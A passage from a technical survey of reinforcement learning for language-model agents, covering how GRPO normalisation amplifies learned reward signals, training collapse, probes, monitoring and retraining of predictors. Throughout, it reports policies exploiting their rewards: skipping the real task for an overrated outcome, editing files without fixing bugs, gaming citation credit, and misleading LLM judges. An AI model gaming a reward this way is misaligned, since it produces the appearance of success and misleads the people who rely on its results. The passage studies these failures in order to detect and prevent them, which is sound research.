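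The collapse occurs when the true rewards in a group vary little compared with the teacher signal, even if not every attempt strictly fails. WebShop, for example, gives partial scores, so attempts can differ even if none is perfect. On a small version of WebShop, success was 60.4% with ordinary GRPO, fell to 1.0% with the prediction reward, and returned to 59.4% without the division.

The score rates the policy's own predictions, which improve when the policy repeats the same behaviour. The experiments therefore test what normalisation does to an exploitable signal, not whether every learned predictor causes a collapse. A sound estimate of task success would rank failed attempts usefully, and amplifying it could help. But GRPO amplifies a ranking just as strongly when it comes from the predictor's errors or from differences of a thousandth that are only noise.

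### Which signals cause a collapse

Wang proposes judging a signal by its variance within groups over the course of training. By this criterion, a signal is most dangerous if it keeps varying while it accounts for most of the differences in reward. A signal that soon becomes the same for every attempt is less dangerous, because no variation remains to amplify.

Results with other rewards partly supported the criterion. An agent rewarded for reporting confidence soon learned to report high confidence every time. Its training did not collapse, but it succeeded in only 38.6% of the test games. Rewarding only increases in prediction accuracy kept the signal varying, and that agent succeeded in 32.1%. A reward for recalling earlier observations also kept varying, but that agent scored 44.3%, level with the baseline, so the criterion can predict harm that doesn't occur.

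Variation alone did not produce the complete collapse either. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random numbers of the same variance, success fell to 23.4%, but the policy did not get stuck at zero. The policy could not raise a random reward. In every collapse caused by the reward, the signal kept varying and the policy could influence it, but some signals with both properties did only limited harm. A predictor's scores usually have both properties while the agent is learning, which is a reason to monitor them but does not mean that training will fail.

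A designer would need to measure how much of the reward spread in each group comes from the teacher signal. Wang's runs recorded only batch averages, so they can't supply this measurement. They did yield a warning rule that raises an alarm once a run has met three conditions:

- the randomness of the policy's choices has declined
- prediction accuracy has reached at least 0.95
- attempts last at least 95% of the maximum length

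Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs and applied the rule to 14 others. The rule detected all three collapses among them, 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance. It also flagged one of the 11 runs that had looked healthy in training, that of the agent rewarded for confidence. Three collapses are too few to establish how reliable the rule is, and Wang did not apply it to the runs that collapsed later. Falling randomness alone was a poor warning, because it also occurred in runs that were learning to succeed.

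### Withdrawing the reward

Lowering λ gradually did not prevent the collapse. In one run, λ fell smoothly towards zero, but the policy began to fail when λ was still about 0.068 and did not recover during the last 30 or so steps, when λ was below 0.01. The early reductions had so little effect because normalisation cancelled λ in all-fail groups, leaving their advantages almost unchanged.

A faster schedule, which brought λ to zero early in training while success was still rising, worked. The run ended at 40.1% in checks during training, compared with 49.5% for the baseline. A team using this approach has to remove the term completely before success starts to fall, without knowing in advance when that will happen.

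Changing the normalisation after a collapse did not restore the policy. Wang took a policy that had been failing every task for 70 steps, stopped dividing by the standard deviation and trained it for another 50 steps. Its success rate was zero at all 11 checks. The change removed the amplified signal, but the policy never completed a task, so it had no true reward to learn from.

### Placebo training losses

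Wang also used the predictions outside the reward. In these runs, GRPO trained the model on the ordinary task reward, while an auxiliary loss taught it to write the correct prediction, much as in standard language-model training. The gradient from the auxiliary loss does not pass through GRPO's normalisation.

Training the 4-billion-parameter model to predict the environment gave success rates of 68.6%, 57.9% and 52.1% on the 140 games in three runs, compared with a baseline average of 44.1%. The gain probably came from the extra training update and not from the information in the predictions, because two placebos did at least as well on average. Training on correct predictions shuffled between steps gave 81.4% and 67.9% in two runs, and training on strings of unrelated words gave 87.1% in one.

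The auxiliary loss was risky too. With the 8-billion-parameter model, two of the three runs on correct predictions collapsed to zero, while the third reached 85.0%. On WebShop, one run finished 3 points above its baseline and another finished 14 points below. Adding a predictor's output as a training loss therefore also requires a placebo comparison and more than one run.

### Phantom advantages

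A simpler signal produces the same failure in mathematics. In *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, Yu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A correct answer earned 1, and every answer lost up to λ for its length. When all five answers to a problem were wrong, the shortest had the highest reward. Yu calls the resulting full-size advantages "phantom advantages" because they reflect no difference in correctness.

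Many GRPO systems can discard groups that provide no useful comparison. Yu varied how the system identified these groups. The table gives percentage accuracy after 40 training steps. The starting model scored about 71.5%.

| Groups removed from the update | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Groups with identical training rewards | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Groups with identical true outcomes | 76.4 | 75.4 | 73.6 |

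Filtering groups by training reward hardly helped, because the length penalty made the rewards for wrong answers differ from one another. That filter removed about 2 of the 32 groups in a healthy batch, while a filter on true outcomes removed 16 to 24. The damaged models gave answers of only a few tokens. In a separate test with an unmodified training program, changing only the filter's criterion raised final accuracy from 16.0% to 76.3%.

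Removing the division by the group's standard deviation also prevented the collapse. In Yu's example, a group of failures has rewards from −0.30 to −0.05. With the division, their advantages span about ±1.4. Without it, they span about ±0.12, while the advantages in a group with both right and wrong answers still span about ±0.7. With no filter and no division, the model finished at 71.8%. On harder mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained the same way reached 67.5%, compared with zero under ordinary GRPO.

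The direction of the signal also mattered. Rewarding longer wrong answers, or wrong answers in the expected format, caused no collapse within 40 steps. Yu suggests that a shortcut does the most damage when it destroys something the task needs, as cutting an answer short does. The λ = 0.3 figures in the table are averages over four runs, but the other results here come from single runs. The length penalty is also a fixed rule, not a learned predictor.

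### When the easier reward wins

Some weights remain unsafe even without the division. Li and colleagues show this with a main reward for correct answers and an extra reward that was easier to earn. The model earned the extra reward for answers under 200 tokens in one setting and for negative final answers in another, where only about 5% of the correct answers were negative.

Correctness still collapsed with equal weights and no division. In the negative-answer setting, a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 3.6% of the problems at least once in four attempts, compared with 48.1% when it trained on correctness alone. This failure comes from the objective, because answering negatively gives a higher average reward when every negative answer is rewarded as much as a correct one and correct answers are hard to find.

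A lower weight should change that, but with ordinary GRPO it was unreliable. Li and colleagues weighted correctness by 0.9 and the extra reward by 0.1 and tried two model sizes in both settings:

| Setting | Model size (parameters) | Trained on correctness alone, % | Weighted sum, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 1.7 billion | 48.1 | 20.2 |
| Short answers | 4 billion | 63.4 | 21.3 |
| Negative answers | 1.7 billion | 48.1 | 4.0 |
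| Negative answers | 4 billion | 63.4 | 61.6 |

The weight was close to harmless in only one of the four cases. For the smaller model, raising the weight on negative answers from 0.1 to 0.5 changed how soon negative answers took over but not the result. Li and colleagues attribute this to normalisation. When no answer in a group is correct, the rewards take only two values, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between them.

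The final rewards in the negative-answer setting support this explanation. At a weight of 0.1, the smaller model ended with a weighted reward of about 0.13 per answer. The model trained on correctness alone, which was right about 31% of the time, would have received about 0.28, so training on the weighted reward led to behaviour that scored worse even on that reward. However, the untrained model was right much less often, so negative answers may also have brought a higher reward at the start. Li and colleagues did not test this weight without the division.

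Their own remedy, trust-anchored gating, gives the extra reward only when the answer is correct. With this gating, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 58.1% of the problems in the short-answer setting, and its answers were 44% shorter than under correctness-only training. Like any bonus reserved for correct results, it gives no signal in groups where every attempt fails.

### Comparing the remedies

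The table shows how each remedy changes the advantages in the four-attempt example. The middle columns give the advantage of the highest-scoring failure when every attempt fails. The last column gives the first attempt's advantage when only that attempt succeeds, with λ = 0.1.

| Method | Best failure, λ = 0.1 | Best failure, λ = 0.001 | Successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.73 |
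| Subtract the mean only | 0.03 | 0.0003 | 0.72 |
| Normalise the true reward, then add λ × centred scores | 0.03 | 0.0003 | 1.70 |
| Normalise reward and scores separately, then weight the scores by λ | 0.13 | 0.0013 | 1.60 |
| Drop all-fail groups | 0 | 0 | 1.73 |

Subtracting only the mean has the most direct experimental support, from both Wang and Yu. It also reduces the extra emphasis that dividing by the standard deviation gives to rare successes on hard tasks. Without the division, the advantage of a lone success in a group of eight falls from 2.65 to 0.875, while that of each success in an evenly split group falls only from 1 to 0.5.

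Adding centred scores after normalising the true reward keeps that emphasis and lets λ control the teacher signal. The JEV experiments used this form, without dividing the scores. They included no comparison with the usual method of dividing the combined reward, so their gains can't be attributed to the normalisation.

Normalising each reward separately rescales every set of scores to the same spread before applying λ. Four failures scored 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 would produce the same advantages as four scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. In Wang's experiments, a version of this method avoided complete collapse but reached only 27.9% and 32.1% in two runs. Li and colleagues saw correctness collapse when they normalised their two rewards separately and added them with equal weight.

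Dropping groups in which every attempt fails removes the worst amplification, but it also removes the groups for which the designer added the predictor. In Wang's run, this filter discarded between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step. The filter must use the true outcome, as Yu's results show, and should also drop groups in which every attempt succeeds. It does not reduce the amplification in mixed groups whose true rewards are nearly equal.

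A designer who has a second way to score each attempt can use disagreement between the scores to reduce the influence of suspicious attempts. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns the disagreement into a reliability between 0 and 1 and applies it before normalising. The order matters because one inflated reward raises the group mean and so lowers the advantage of every other attempt.

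Suppose seven of eight attempts have a reward of 0 and the eighth has an inflated reward with a reliability of 0.01.

| How reliability enters | Inflated attempt | Each other attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the finished GRPO advantages | 0.026 | −0.378 |
| Use it in an ordinary weighted mean and standard deviation | 0.265 | −0.038 |
| STAR-GRPO (largest possible size) | 0.010 | 0.0014 |

Reducing the inflated attempt's advantage after normalisation leaves the other seven attempts with large, undeserved penalties. STAR-GRPO instead gives the suspicious reward little influence on the group's centre and limits the size of each advantage. It also multiplies the group's update by the group's average reliability, because relative weights alone would cancel if every score were equally doubtful, just as λ does.

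Tian and colleagues tested the method on medical questions with a 4-billion-parameter model. One language model scored answers against a list of criteria, and another scored them without the list. A third, not used in training, rated the final policies. It gave STAR-GRPO an average score of 0.317 and ordinary GRPO 0.271, although STAR-GRPO had the lower training score (0.549 against 0.564). This is encouraging for learned scores, but the test used single answers, not long agent tasks. The method also needs two scores for every attempt. If both predictors overrate a cold mug on the table by the same amount, their scores show no disagreement and the method does not reduce the error.

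### Whether Adam cancels the weight too

After GRPO has computed its advantages, most training systems pass the gradient to an optimiser such as Adam, which performs another kind of normalisation. For each parameter, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient, m, and of its square, v, and changes the parameter by

learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

Here ε is Adam's own small constant. If every gradient from the start of training is k times as large, m and √v are too, so the update stays the same. *CreditFilter* (2026) proves this for ε = 0, as long as the system does not clip large gradients.

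Adam does not remove λ as GRPO does, because it acts after all the groups in a batch have been combined. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for training data from several sources, where Adam cancels a common scale but leaves the sources' relative weights in the gradient unchanged. If GRPO subtracts only the mean, all-fail groups therefore still contribute less to the gradient than groups that contain a success. Dividing by each group's standard deviation puts their contributions on the same scale before Adam acts.

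The protection weakens when a batch contains no successes. With 32 attempts per batch and a 1% success rate, this happens in 72% of batches. If every batch since the start of training has had no successes and the teacher signal supplies the whole gradient, λ is a common factor in all the gradients and Adam cancels it. Other terms, such as a KL penalty, can prevent this because they don't shrink with λ.

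A drop in the gradient later in training does shrink the update for a while, because Adam's average of squared gradients changes slowly. Suppose a parameter's gradient is constant for 100 updates and then falls to 1% of its former size. By the formula in *CreditFilter*, with Adam's usual settings, the update 50 steps later is still only about 2% of its original size. Adam would eventually restore the update to full size, but a short training run may end before then.

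Adam's ε also stops it from compensating for a very small weight. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) calculates this limit for a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The update falls to half the size it would have under full compensation when the coefficient times the typical gradient per parameter equals ε. For a gradient with norm 1 spread evenly over 4 billion parameters, and a typical ε of 10⁻⁸, this happens at a coefficient of about 0.0006. Above this level, a policy that never succeeds can still follow the predictor at nearly full speed, even without GRPO's division.

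## Testing the predictor and keeping it accurate as the policy changes

A small λ doesn't reliably limit the harm from a bad score, so a team also needs to check the score itself. It can test the predictor on deliberate cheats before training and compare the score with true success during training. If the two diverge, the team can stop training or retrain the predictor.

### Probes before training

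A probe is an attempt the designer builds to earn a high score without doing the task. Hu and colleagues run 14 probes before accepting a TEV task, which is a good example to follow. Each probe must score zero on both the pass-or-fail check and the progress score. The probes include submitting nothing, submitting a correctly formatted file with minimal content, copying the input, hard-coding the answer to one version of the task, and looking up private data. A workspace the agent has not touched must also score zero.

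Their other checks are just as useful for a learned predictor. Damaging the part of the work that earned a reward must lower that reward, and undoing finished work must lower the score. Rewriting a correct output without changing its meaning must not change the grade, and a plausible but outdated output must fail.

A learned predictor needs a different pass mark, because a score that estimates the chance of success should not be zero at the start. If the policy completes the mug task 5% of the time, the untouched kitchen should score 0.05. The designer can instead require that a probe gains nothing over the situation it started from, within a tolerance smaller than the value of a typical useful step. For the mug task, the probes might be:

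| Probe | Required result |
|---|---|
| Do nothing for 20 steps | No rise in score |
| Open and close a drawer 20 times | No rise in score |
| Write "the mug is now hot" without heating it | No rise in score |
| Put the cold mug on the table | Lower score than holding the hot mug |
| Heat the mug, cool it, then put it on the table | Same score as the cold mug on the table |
| Complete the task in a differently described kitchen | Same score as in the original kitchen |

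Each probe needs many variants because a learned model may react to the wording. If 14 probes with 20 variants each produce no failures, the true failure rate on similar variants could still be about 1%. At that rate, a policy that tries 100 variants has a 63% chance of finding one that works. The probes also can't reveal a cheat that nobody thought of.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends testing a reward on good, bad and nearly correct examples before training. Otherwise a mistake in the reward looks like a failure to learn.

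### A trial with optimisation

Probes test the predictor on cases the designer thought of, but during training it will have to score whatever the policy produces. In their survey of reward models for reasoning, Liu and colleagues advise testing a process reward model under policy optimisation, because a model that does well on fixed data may behave differently once a policy is trained to maximise its scores.

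Best-of-n selection can test the predictor before any policy training. The team samples 64 attempts at each of several tasks, picks the attempt the predictor scores highest from groups of 1, 4, 16 and 64, and checks how often the chosen attempts succeed. If success falls as n grows, as it did in the WebShop search, the predictor is not ready. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because training may move the policy further than the 3.2 nats that choosing the best of 64 does.

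The same attempts show whether the first updates are likely to help. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, assume that a small update changes the probability of each attempt in proportion to its advantage under the predictor. The expected change in true reward is then

ΔJ ≈ η × average of (predictor's advantage × true reward)

where η is the size of the update. The average is positive when the predictor tends to prefer the attempts that are really better. In a group where every attempt fails, the true reward is zero throughout and the formula gives no information, so the team needs tasks that the policy sometimes completes.

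Ye and Benton needed about a thousand samples to measure the related correlation cleanly. Among predictors built in the same way, those with a higher correlation usually trained better policies. But in some of their runs the true reward fell while the correlation was still positive, so checks during training are necessary even when the predictor tests well.

### What to record during training

The essential test compares the predictor's score with the true reward on held-out tasks, which neither the policy nor the predictor has trained on. Verma recommends saving every attempt with its tool calls, each part of its reward and the version of the reward code. The team can then find out which part of the reward the policy is exploiting and rescore old attempts after the reward changes.

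Attempt length, step counts and tool use often show how a policy is earning its score. When Hu and colleagues rewarded the progress score at every turn, instead of the change in it, attempts grew longer and more of them reached the length limit before submitting. The average partial score was 0.29 under both rules, so the problem would not have shown up in that measure alone. The policy rewarded for the score solved 6% of the 18 tasks at least once in five attempts, and the policy rewarded for the change solved 11%, a difference of only one task.

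The table shows invented figures for the mug task. The team checks the policy every 50 updates on the same 500 held-out tasks.

| Update | Average score after 8 actions | True success, % | Attempts that use the microwave, % | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 20 | 55 | 24 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 31 | 68 | 21 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 38 | 74 | 19 |
| 150 | 0.51 | 40 | 71 | 17 |
| 200 | 0.62 | 35 | 58 | 14 |
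| 250 | 0.74 | 22 | 34 | 10 |

At update 200, success has fallen by five points while the score is still rising, so the team should stop training and go back to the version saved at update 150. Success fell because the policy has begun to skip the heating, as the microwave column shows.

An earlier sign appears by update 150. If Φ is accurate, its average at a fixed point in the attempt should equal the success rate, but it is 11 points too high, about five times the standard error of the measured success rate. A predictor that had merely become outdated while the policy improved would be too low, so the high average suggests that the policy is finding situations the predictor overrates.

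### How many held-out tasks

To detect a fall of size Δ in 80% of cases, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the team needs roughly

n = 7.84 × v / Δ²

tasks, where v is the variance of the difference on one task. If each check uses a fresh set of tasks and success falls from 40% to 35%, v is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.47, and each check needs about 1,470 tasks.

Using the same tasks each time reduces this number. Suppose the newer policy fails on 10% of all tasks where the older one succeeded, and succeeds on another 5% where the older one failed. Then v is 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475 and n is about 460. The five-point fall in the table is 2.9 standard errors with 500 tasks, but only 1.3 with 100. This reduction disappears if the policy's results on each task are mostly random, because many tasks then change result even when the policy has not changed.

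Checking often also produces more false alarms, so a team should confirm a drop on further tasks before discarding a run. The best of several saved versions owes part of its score to luck, so its final evaluation should use tasks that were not used to choose it. Verma chose a search agent using about 36 questions per dataset, and its accuracy on one dataset was 66.7% on those questions but 55.6% on a test of 500.

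Substitutes for true success can give false alarms as well as false reassurance. Verma stopped another run because the policy's choices had become less random, although its validation score was 0.586 and rising. After he resumed it, the score reached 0.653. The variance-based warning from the dark room experiments is a reason to measure true success sooner, but neither it nor a KL budget replaces that measurement. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* calls detecting over-optimisation without measuring the success rate an open question.

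### Activity without repairs

Verma's account of training a 14-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs shows why counts of useful-looking actions are poor evidence. The model worked on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source programs. When the model was rewarded only for passing the tests, training collapsed within about 30 steps and the model's outputs shrank to around four tokens.

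Later versions also rewarded output length, running commands and producing a change to the code. This gave a training signal to groups in which every attempt had failed, and the sixth version ran stably for 146 steps. But the model edited files and ran tests without repairing more bugs. Only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the average reward fell from 0.196 at step 16 to 0.181 at the end.

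Verma concludes that the reward trained the agent for activity instead of repair. He also lists the small number of tasks, the limits of the model and the difficulty of crediting single turns, so the reward may not be the only cause. The result shows that restoring a signal to all-fail groups is not enough if the signal measures the wrong thing, but it is not a clear case of over-optimisation because the total reward did not rise.

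Verma's search agent is a clearer case of reward exploitation. Its reward combined a score for the answer with credit for citing retrieved text and penalties for wasted or invalid searches. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training reward rose to about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training later collapsed, and it collapsed again after Verma doubled the length limit, which suggests that truncated answers were not the cause. He stopped the exploitation by scaling the credit and penalties in proportion to a measure of correctness. For tasks where success is rare, he suggests rewarding changes that a program can confirm, such as a form containing the right values, rather than the act of filling it in.

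These rewards were fixed rules, but a learned predictor can make the same mistake if most of the successful attempts in its data contain many edits and test runs.

### Retraining on the policy's own attempts

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports the pattern in the checkpoint table. With a predictor trained on 10,000 attempts, the predicted reward on validation tasks kept rising while success peaked and then fell. The paper attributes such failures to the policy moving too far from the attempts the predictor was trained on, and to the predictor having too few attempts to generalise well. Its method therefore collects new attempts after each round of policy training and trains the next predictor on them.

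The source of the training data can matter more than its quantity. *PRM-BAS* (2025) trained two process reward models, each on solutions from a different vision-language model, and compared how well they guided one of those vision-language models. The reward model trained on the guided model's own solutions did significantly better than the other, and about as well as one trained on both sets together.

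In robotics, the policy's attempts can serve as negative examples. Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PROGRESSOR*, train a predictor on expert videos to estimate how far an image lies between a starting image and a goal image. During reinforcement learning they continue to train it on the expert videos, but they also "push back" its estimates for images from the robot's own attempts. The target for each of these images is

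0.9 × the predictor's current estimate

When the robot finds a situation that the predictor overrates, the reward for that situation falls each time the predictor trains on it. In the mug task, experts never leave a cold mug on the table, so only this downward correction would affect the score for doing so.

If experts and the robot both visit a situation, the two kinds of training compete. Suppose the expert label is y, both use squared error, and the situation is k times as common in the robot's images as in the experts'. The score settles where the two pulls cancel:

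(y − Φ) = k × 0.1Φ, so Φ = y / (1 + 0.1k)

For y = 0.8, the score is 0.73 if the situation is equally common in both sets of images and 0.42 if it is nine times as common in the robot's images, so the method can penalise a good situation just because the robot is often in it.

Ayalew and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, with 100 expert demonstrations each and no reward from the environment. In averages over five runs, push-back helped most when the robot had to open a door or use a hammer. On a simple reaching task, the robot did very well early on but then got worse, and it declined less without push-back. They suggest that the predictor had begun to penalise behaviour that closely resembled the expert's.

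### PRIME and labels from outcomes

PRIME (Cui et al., 2025) retrains the predictor for reasoning tasks without treating every new attempt as bad. It trains a second language model alongside the policy during the run, using only whether each final answer was correct (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024, later updated).

The reward for token t, rₜ, is a log-ratio like the action rewards in *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, but it compares the scoring model with a reference model. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), the predicted chance that the whole answer is correct is

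σ(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the cross-entropy between this prediction and the real outcome.

Suppose the rewards in a three-part answer are 0.8, −0.2 and 0.9. They sum to 1.5, which gives a predicted chance of 0.82 that the answer is correct. If the answer is wrong, the slope of the loss is 0.82 for each of the three rewards, so this one answer doesn't show which part was at fault. The predictor can learn that only by comparing many answers. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* adds that training fits sums over complete answers, while the policy receives scores for unfinished ones, so the step scores may be less reliable than the totals.

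The totals follow the outcomes fairly well. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) compared PRIME and two related predictors with the real outcome during training. Within groups of attempts at the same task, the rank correlation settled between 0.5 and 0.75. Ignoring ties, the predictors therefore put between 75% and 88% of pairs in the right order. A policy could still exploit the pairs they put in the wrong order.

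PRIME adds its token rewards to the outcome reward and does not divide by a group's standard deviation, so it avoids the cancellation of λ described in the previous section. According to *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), PRIME applies only to tasks with pass-or-fail outcomes.

### Why retraining can be unstable

New outcome labels correct a mistake only if the predictor can distinguish the bad cases from the good ones. Suppose the task is to heat a mug in the microwave and put it on the table. Of 200 recorded attempts that end with a mug on the table, 190 succeed, so the predictor scores that outcome 0.95. The policy then learns to skip the microwave and adds 400 failures with a cold mug. If the predictor learns to use the mug's temperature, it will score hot mugs high and cold mugs near zero. If it still relies on the mug's position, it will score both 190/600,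 or about 0.32, which discourages the policy from finishing the task properly.

Once the predictor learns to score a bad outcome low, such as a cold mug, the policy stops producing it. If the team then trains the predictor only on recent attempts, the data soon contains no cold mugs, their score can drift up again, and the policy can return to producing them. Keeping a sample of old attempts in the training data reduces this risk, though those attempts show what an older policy could do from each situation.

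If a weak policy succeeds 1% of the time, 53% of batches of 64 attempts contain no success. The cross-entropy loss on such a batch is lowest when the predictor scores every attempt zero, which would remove the signal the policy needs. Mixing in older successes prevents this but makes the scores too high unless the team corrects for the added successes.

The policy keeps training on the predictor's scores between updates, so retraining the predictor too rarely gives it time to exploit an error. Retraining on small batches makes the reward change for reasons unrelated to the policy's behaviour. Retraining the predictor may also not restore a policy that has already collapsed. Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse, so in some of their methods they check the true reward every 50 steps and stop training soon after it falls.

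### Updating the proxy from expert feedback

Ye and Benton (May 2026) study tasks where no program can check the result and expert judgement is expensive. They train a policy against a cheaper proxy reward, collect new expert feedback on the policy's current outputs, update the proxy and continue training. A stronger language model stood in for the expert. Claude Opus 4.1 assessed short stories by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 assessed plans for alignment experiments by Claude Haiku 4.5. The model the policy started from also served as the proxy.

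Training directly on the expert's scores used up to about 100,000 expert assessments and raised the scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of that gain each method recovered.

| Task | Update to the proxy | Gain recovered | Saving in expert assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | None | 8% | – |
| Stories | New grading prompts | up to 35% | 50 times fewer |
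| Stories | Fine-tuning on smaller samples | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer |
| Stories | Fine-tuning on larger samples | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Plans | None | 39% | – |
| Plans | New grading prompts | about 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Plans | Fine-tuning | 100% | 10 times fewer |

Rewriting the grading prompt helped with stories, mostly in the first round, but not with plans. Fine-tuning worked much better. The smallest version for stories used 3,000 assessments at the start and 1,500 more after every 500 training steps. The largest used 20,000 at the start and 10,000 more after every 800 steps.

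The expert's written feedback mattered as well as its scores. When Ye and Benton trained the proxy to predict only the score, using as many assessments as the largest version, the policy over-optimised it within 200 steps of each proxy update. The proxy matched the expert well just after each update but quickly became less accurate as the policy changed. A proxy trained on the written feedback without the scores did as well as one trained on both.

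Monitoring takes a large share of the expert assessments. Each check for over-optimisation used 100, and with the prompt-based methods most of the assessments went on these checks and on choosing between prompts. Some of the smaller fine-tuning runs still became unstable in later rounds despite retraining.

Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and a language model's judgements are simpler than real experts'. Each task also asked for a single piece of writing, so the savings may not carry over to agents that take dozens of steps. The results are still good evidence that a proxy can support much longer training if developers keep correcting it on the policy's current outputs.

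### Taking the lowest of several scores

A team can also train several predictors and use a pessimistic score, such as the lowest. This helps when the predictors make different mistakes. The table uses invented scores to compare two situations from the mug task.

| Situation | Scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot mug in hand | 0.50, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Cold mug on the table, one predictor right | 0.80, 0.25, 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
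| Cold mug on the table, all predictors wrong | 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

If one of the three predictors gives the cold mug a low score, averaging the scores still slightly favours the cold mug, but taking the lowest score favours the hot one. If all three learned to rely on the mug's position, neither rule helps. Taking the lowest score may also penalise a good method, because the predictors may disagree about it simply because it is new.

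*Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested ensembles of reward models trained on human preferences and found that they reduce reward hacking but don't prevent several of the exploits it examined. Earlier work by Coste and colleagues was more optimistic but used artificial labels. *Helping or Herding?* also points out that an ensemble whose members differ only in their final training captures the uncertainty from a limited set of comparisons, but not the uncertainty in the pretrained model they share.

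Using a wider variety of judges may not prevent over-optimisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to answer school-level mathematics problems, using the combined judgements of several language models as the reward. This reward was smoother than a single judge's, but as with one judge, accuracy rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy had apparently found answers that misled all the judges.

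*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) describes versions of the idea that need less compute, including one that approximates the uncertainty of a single reward model. PROGRESSOR similarly subtracts a penalty for uncertain predictions from the progress estimate. A single model can still be wrong when its estimated uncertainty is low, so these methods don't replace tests against the true reward.

### Training without a learned reward

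In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek avoided the problem on reasoning tasks by using fixed rules instead of a learned reward. The rules checked the correctness and format of answers to mathematics, programming and logic problems. DeepSeek rejected learned models of whole answers and of single steps, saying that policies exploit them in large-scale training and that retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the system. The accuracy of its first model, R1-Zero, on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

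Such a reward works best when the starting model already succeeds fairly often. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question. If every answer had a 15.6% chance of being correct, only 7% of groups would contain no correct answer. An untrained 27-billion-parameter model solved about 3% of TEV's tasks, and at that rate about 60% of groups of 16 would contain no successful attempt. Both shares are larger in practice because success rates vary between tasks.

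DeepSeek used learned rewards where it had no reliable rule for scoring answers. It trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers and a safety model on 106,000 labelled examples. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. Limiting the steps gives the policy less time to find errors in the reward models, but the team has to know roughly when exploitation begins.

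Later systems differ on whether to use a learned reward. Hu and colleagues base TEV's rewards on its exact answer key, with no learned model. *FLARE* (2026) uses a learned reward for coding agents. It trains a 4-billion-parameter model to label each step as safe, a trivial risk or a critical risk, and to explain the label. To set the size of the reward, the system replays recorded attempts from different steps and measures how often each kind of step leads to success. If 40% of replays succeed overall and 50% succeed after steps labelled safe, the basic reward for a safe step is (0.5 − 0.4)/0.4, or 0.25. Adding these rewards to reinforcement learning improved results on four software benchmarks by a relative average of 9.19%, which would raise a success rate of 30% to about 33%.

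*FLARE* also protects against repetition by multiplying each reward by

1 − (number of times the agent used this action / total number of steps)

If an agent takes one action N times and m other steps, the repeated action can earn at most N × m/(N + m) times the basic reward, which is always less than m times that reward. An agent that only reviewed its slides, like the one that called the review tool on all 35 turns, would earn nothing from these rewards. But the factor m/(N + m) also shrinks penalties, so an agent that keeps repeating a harmful action loses less each time.
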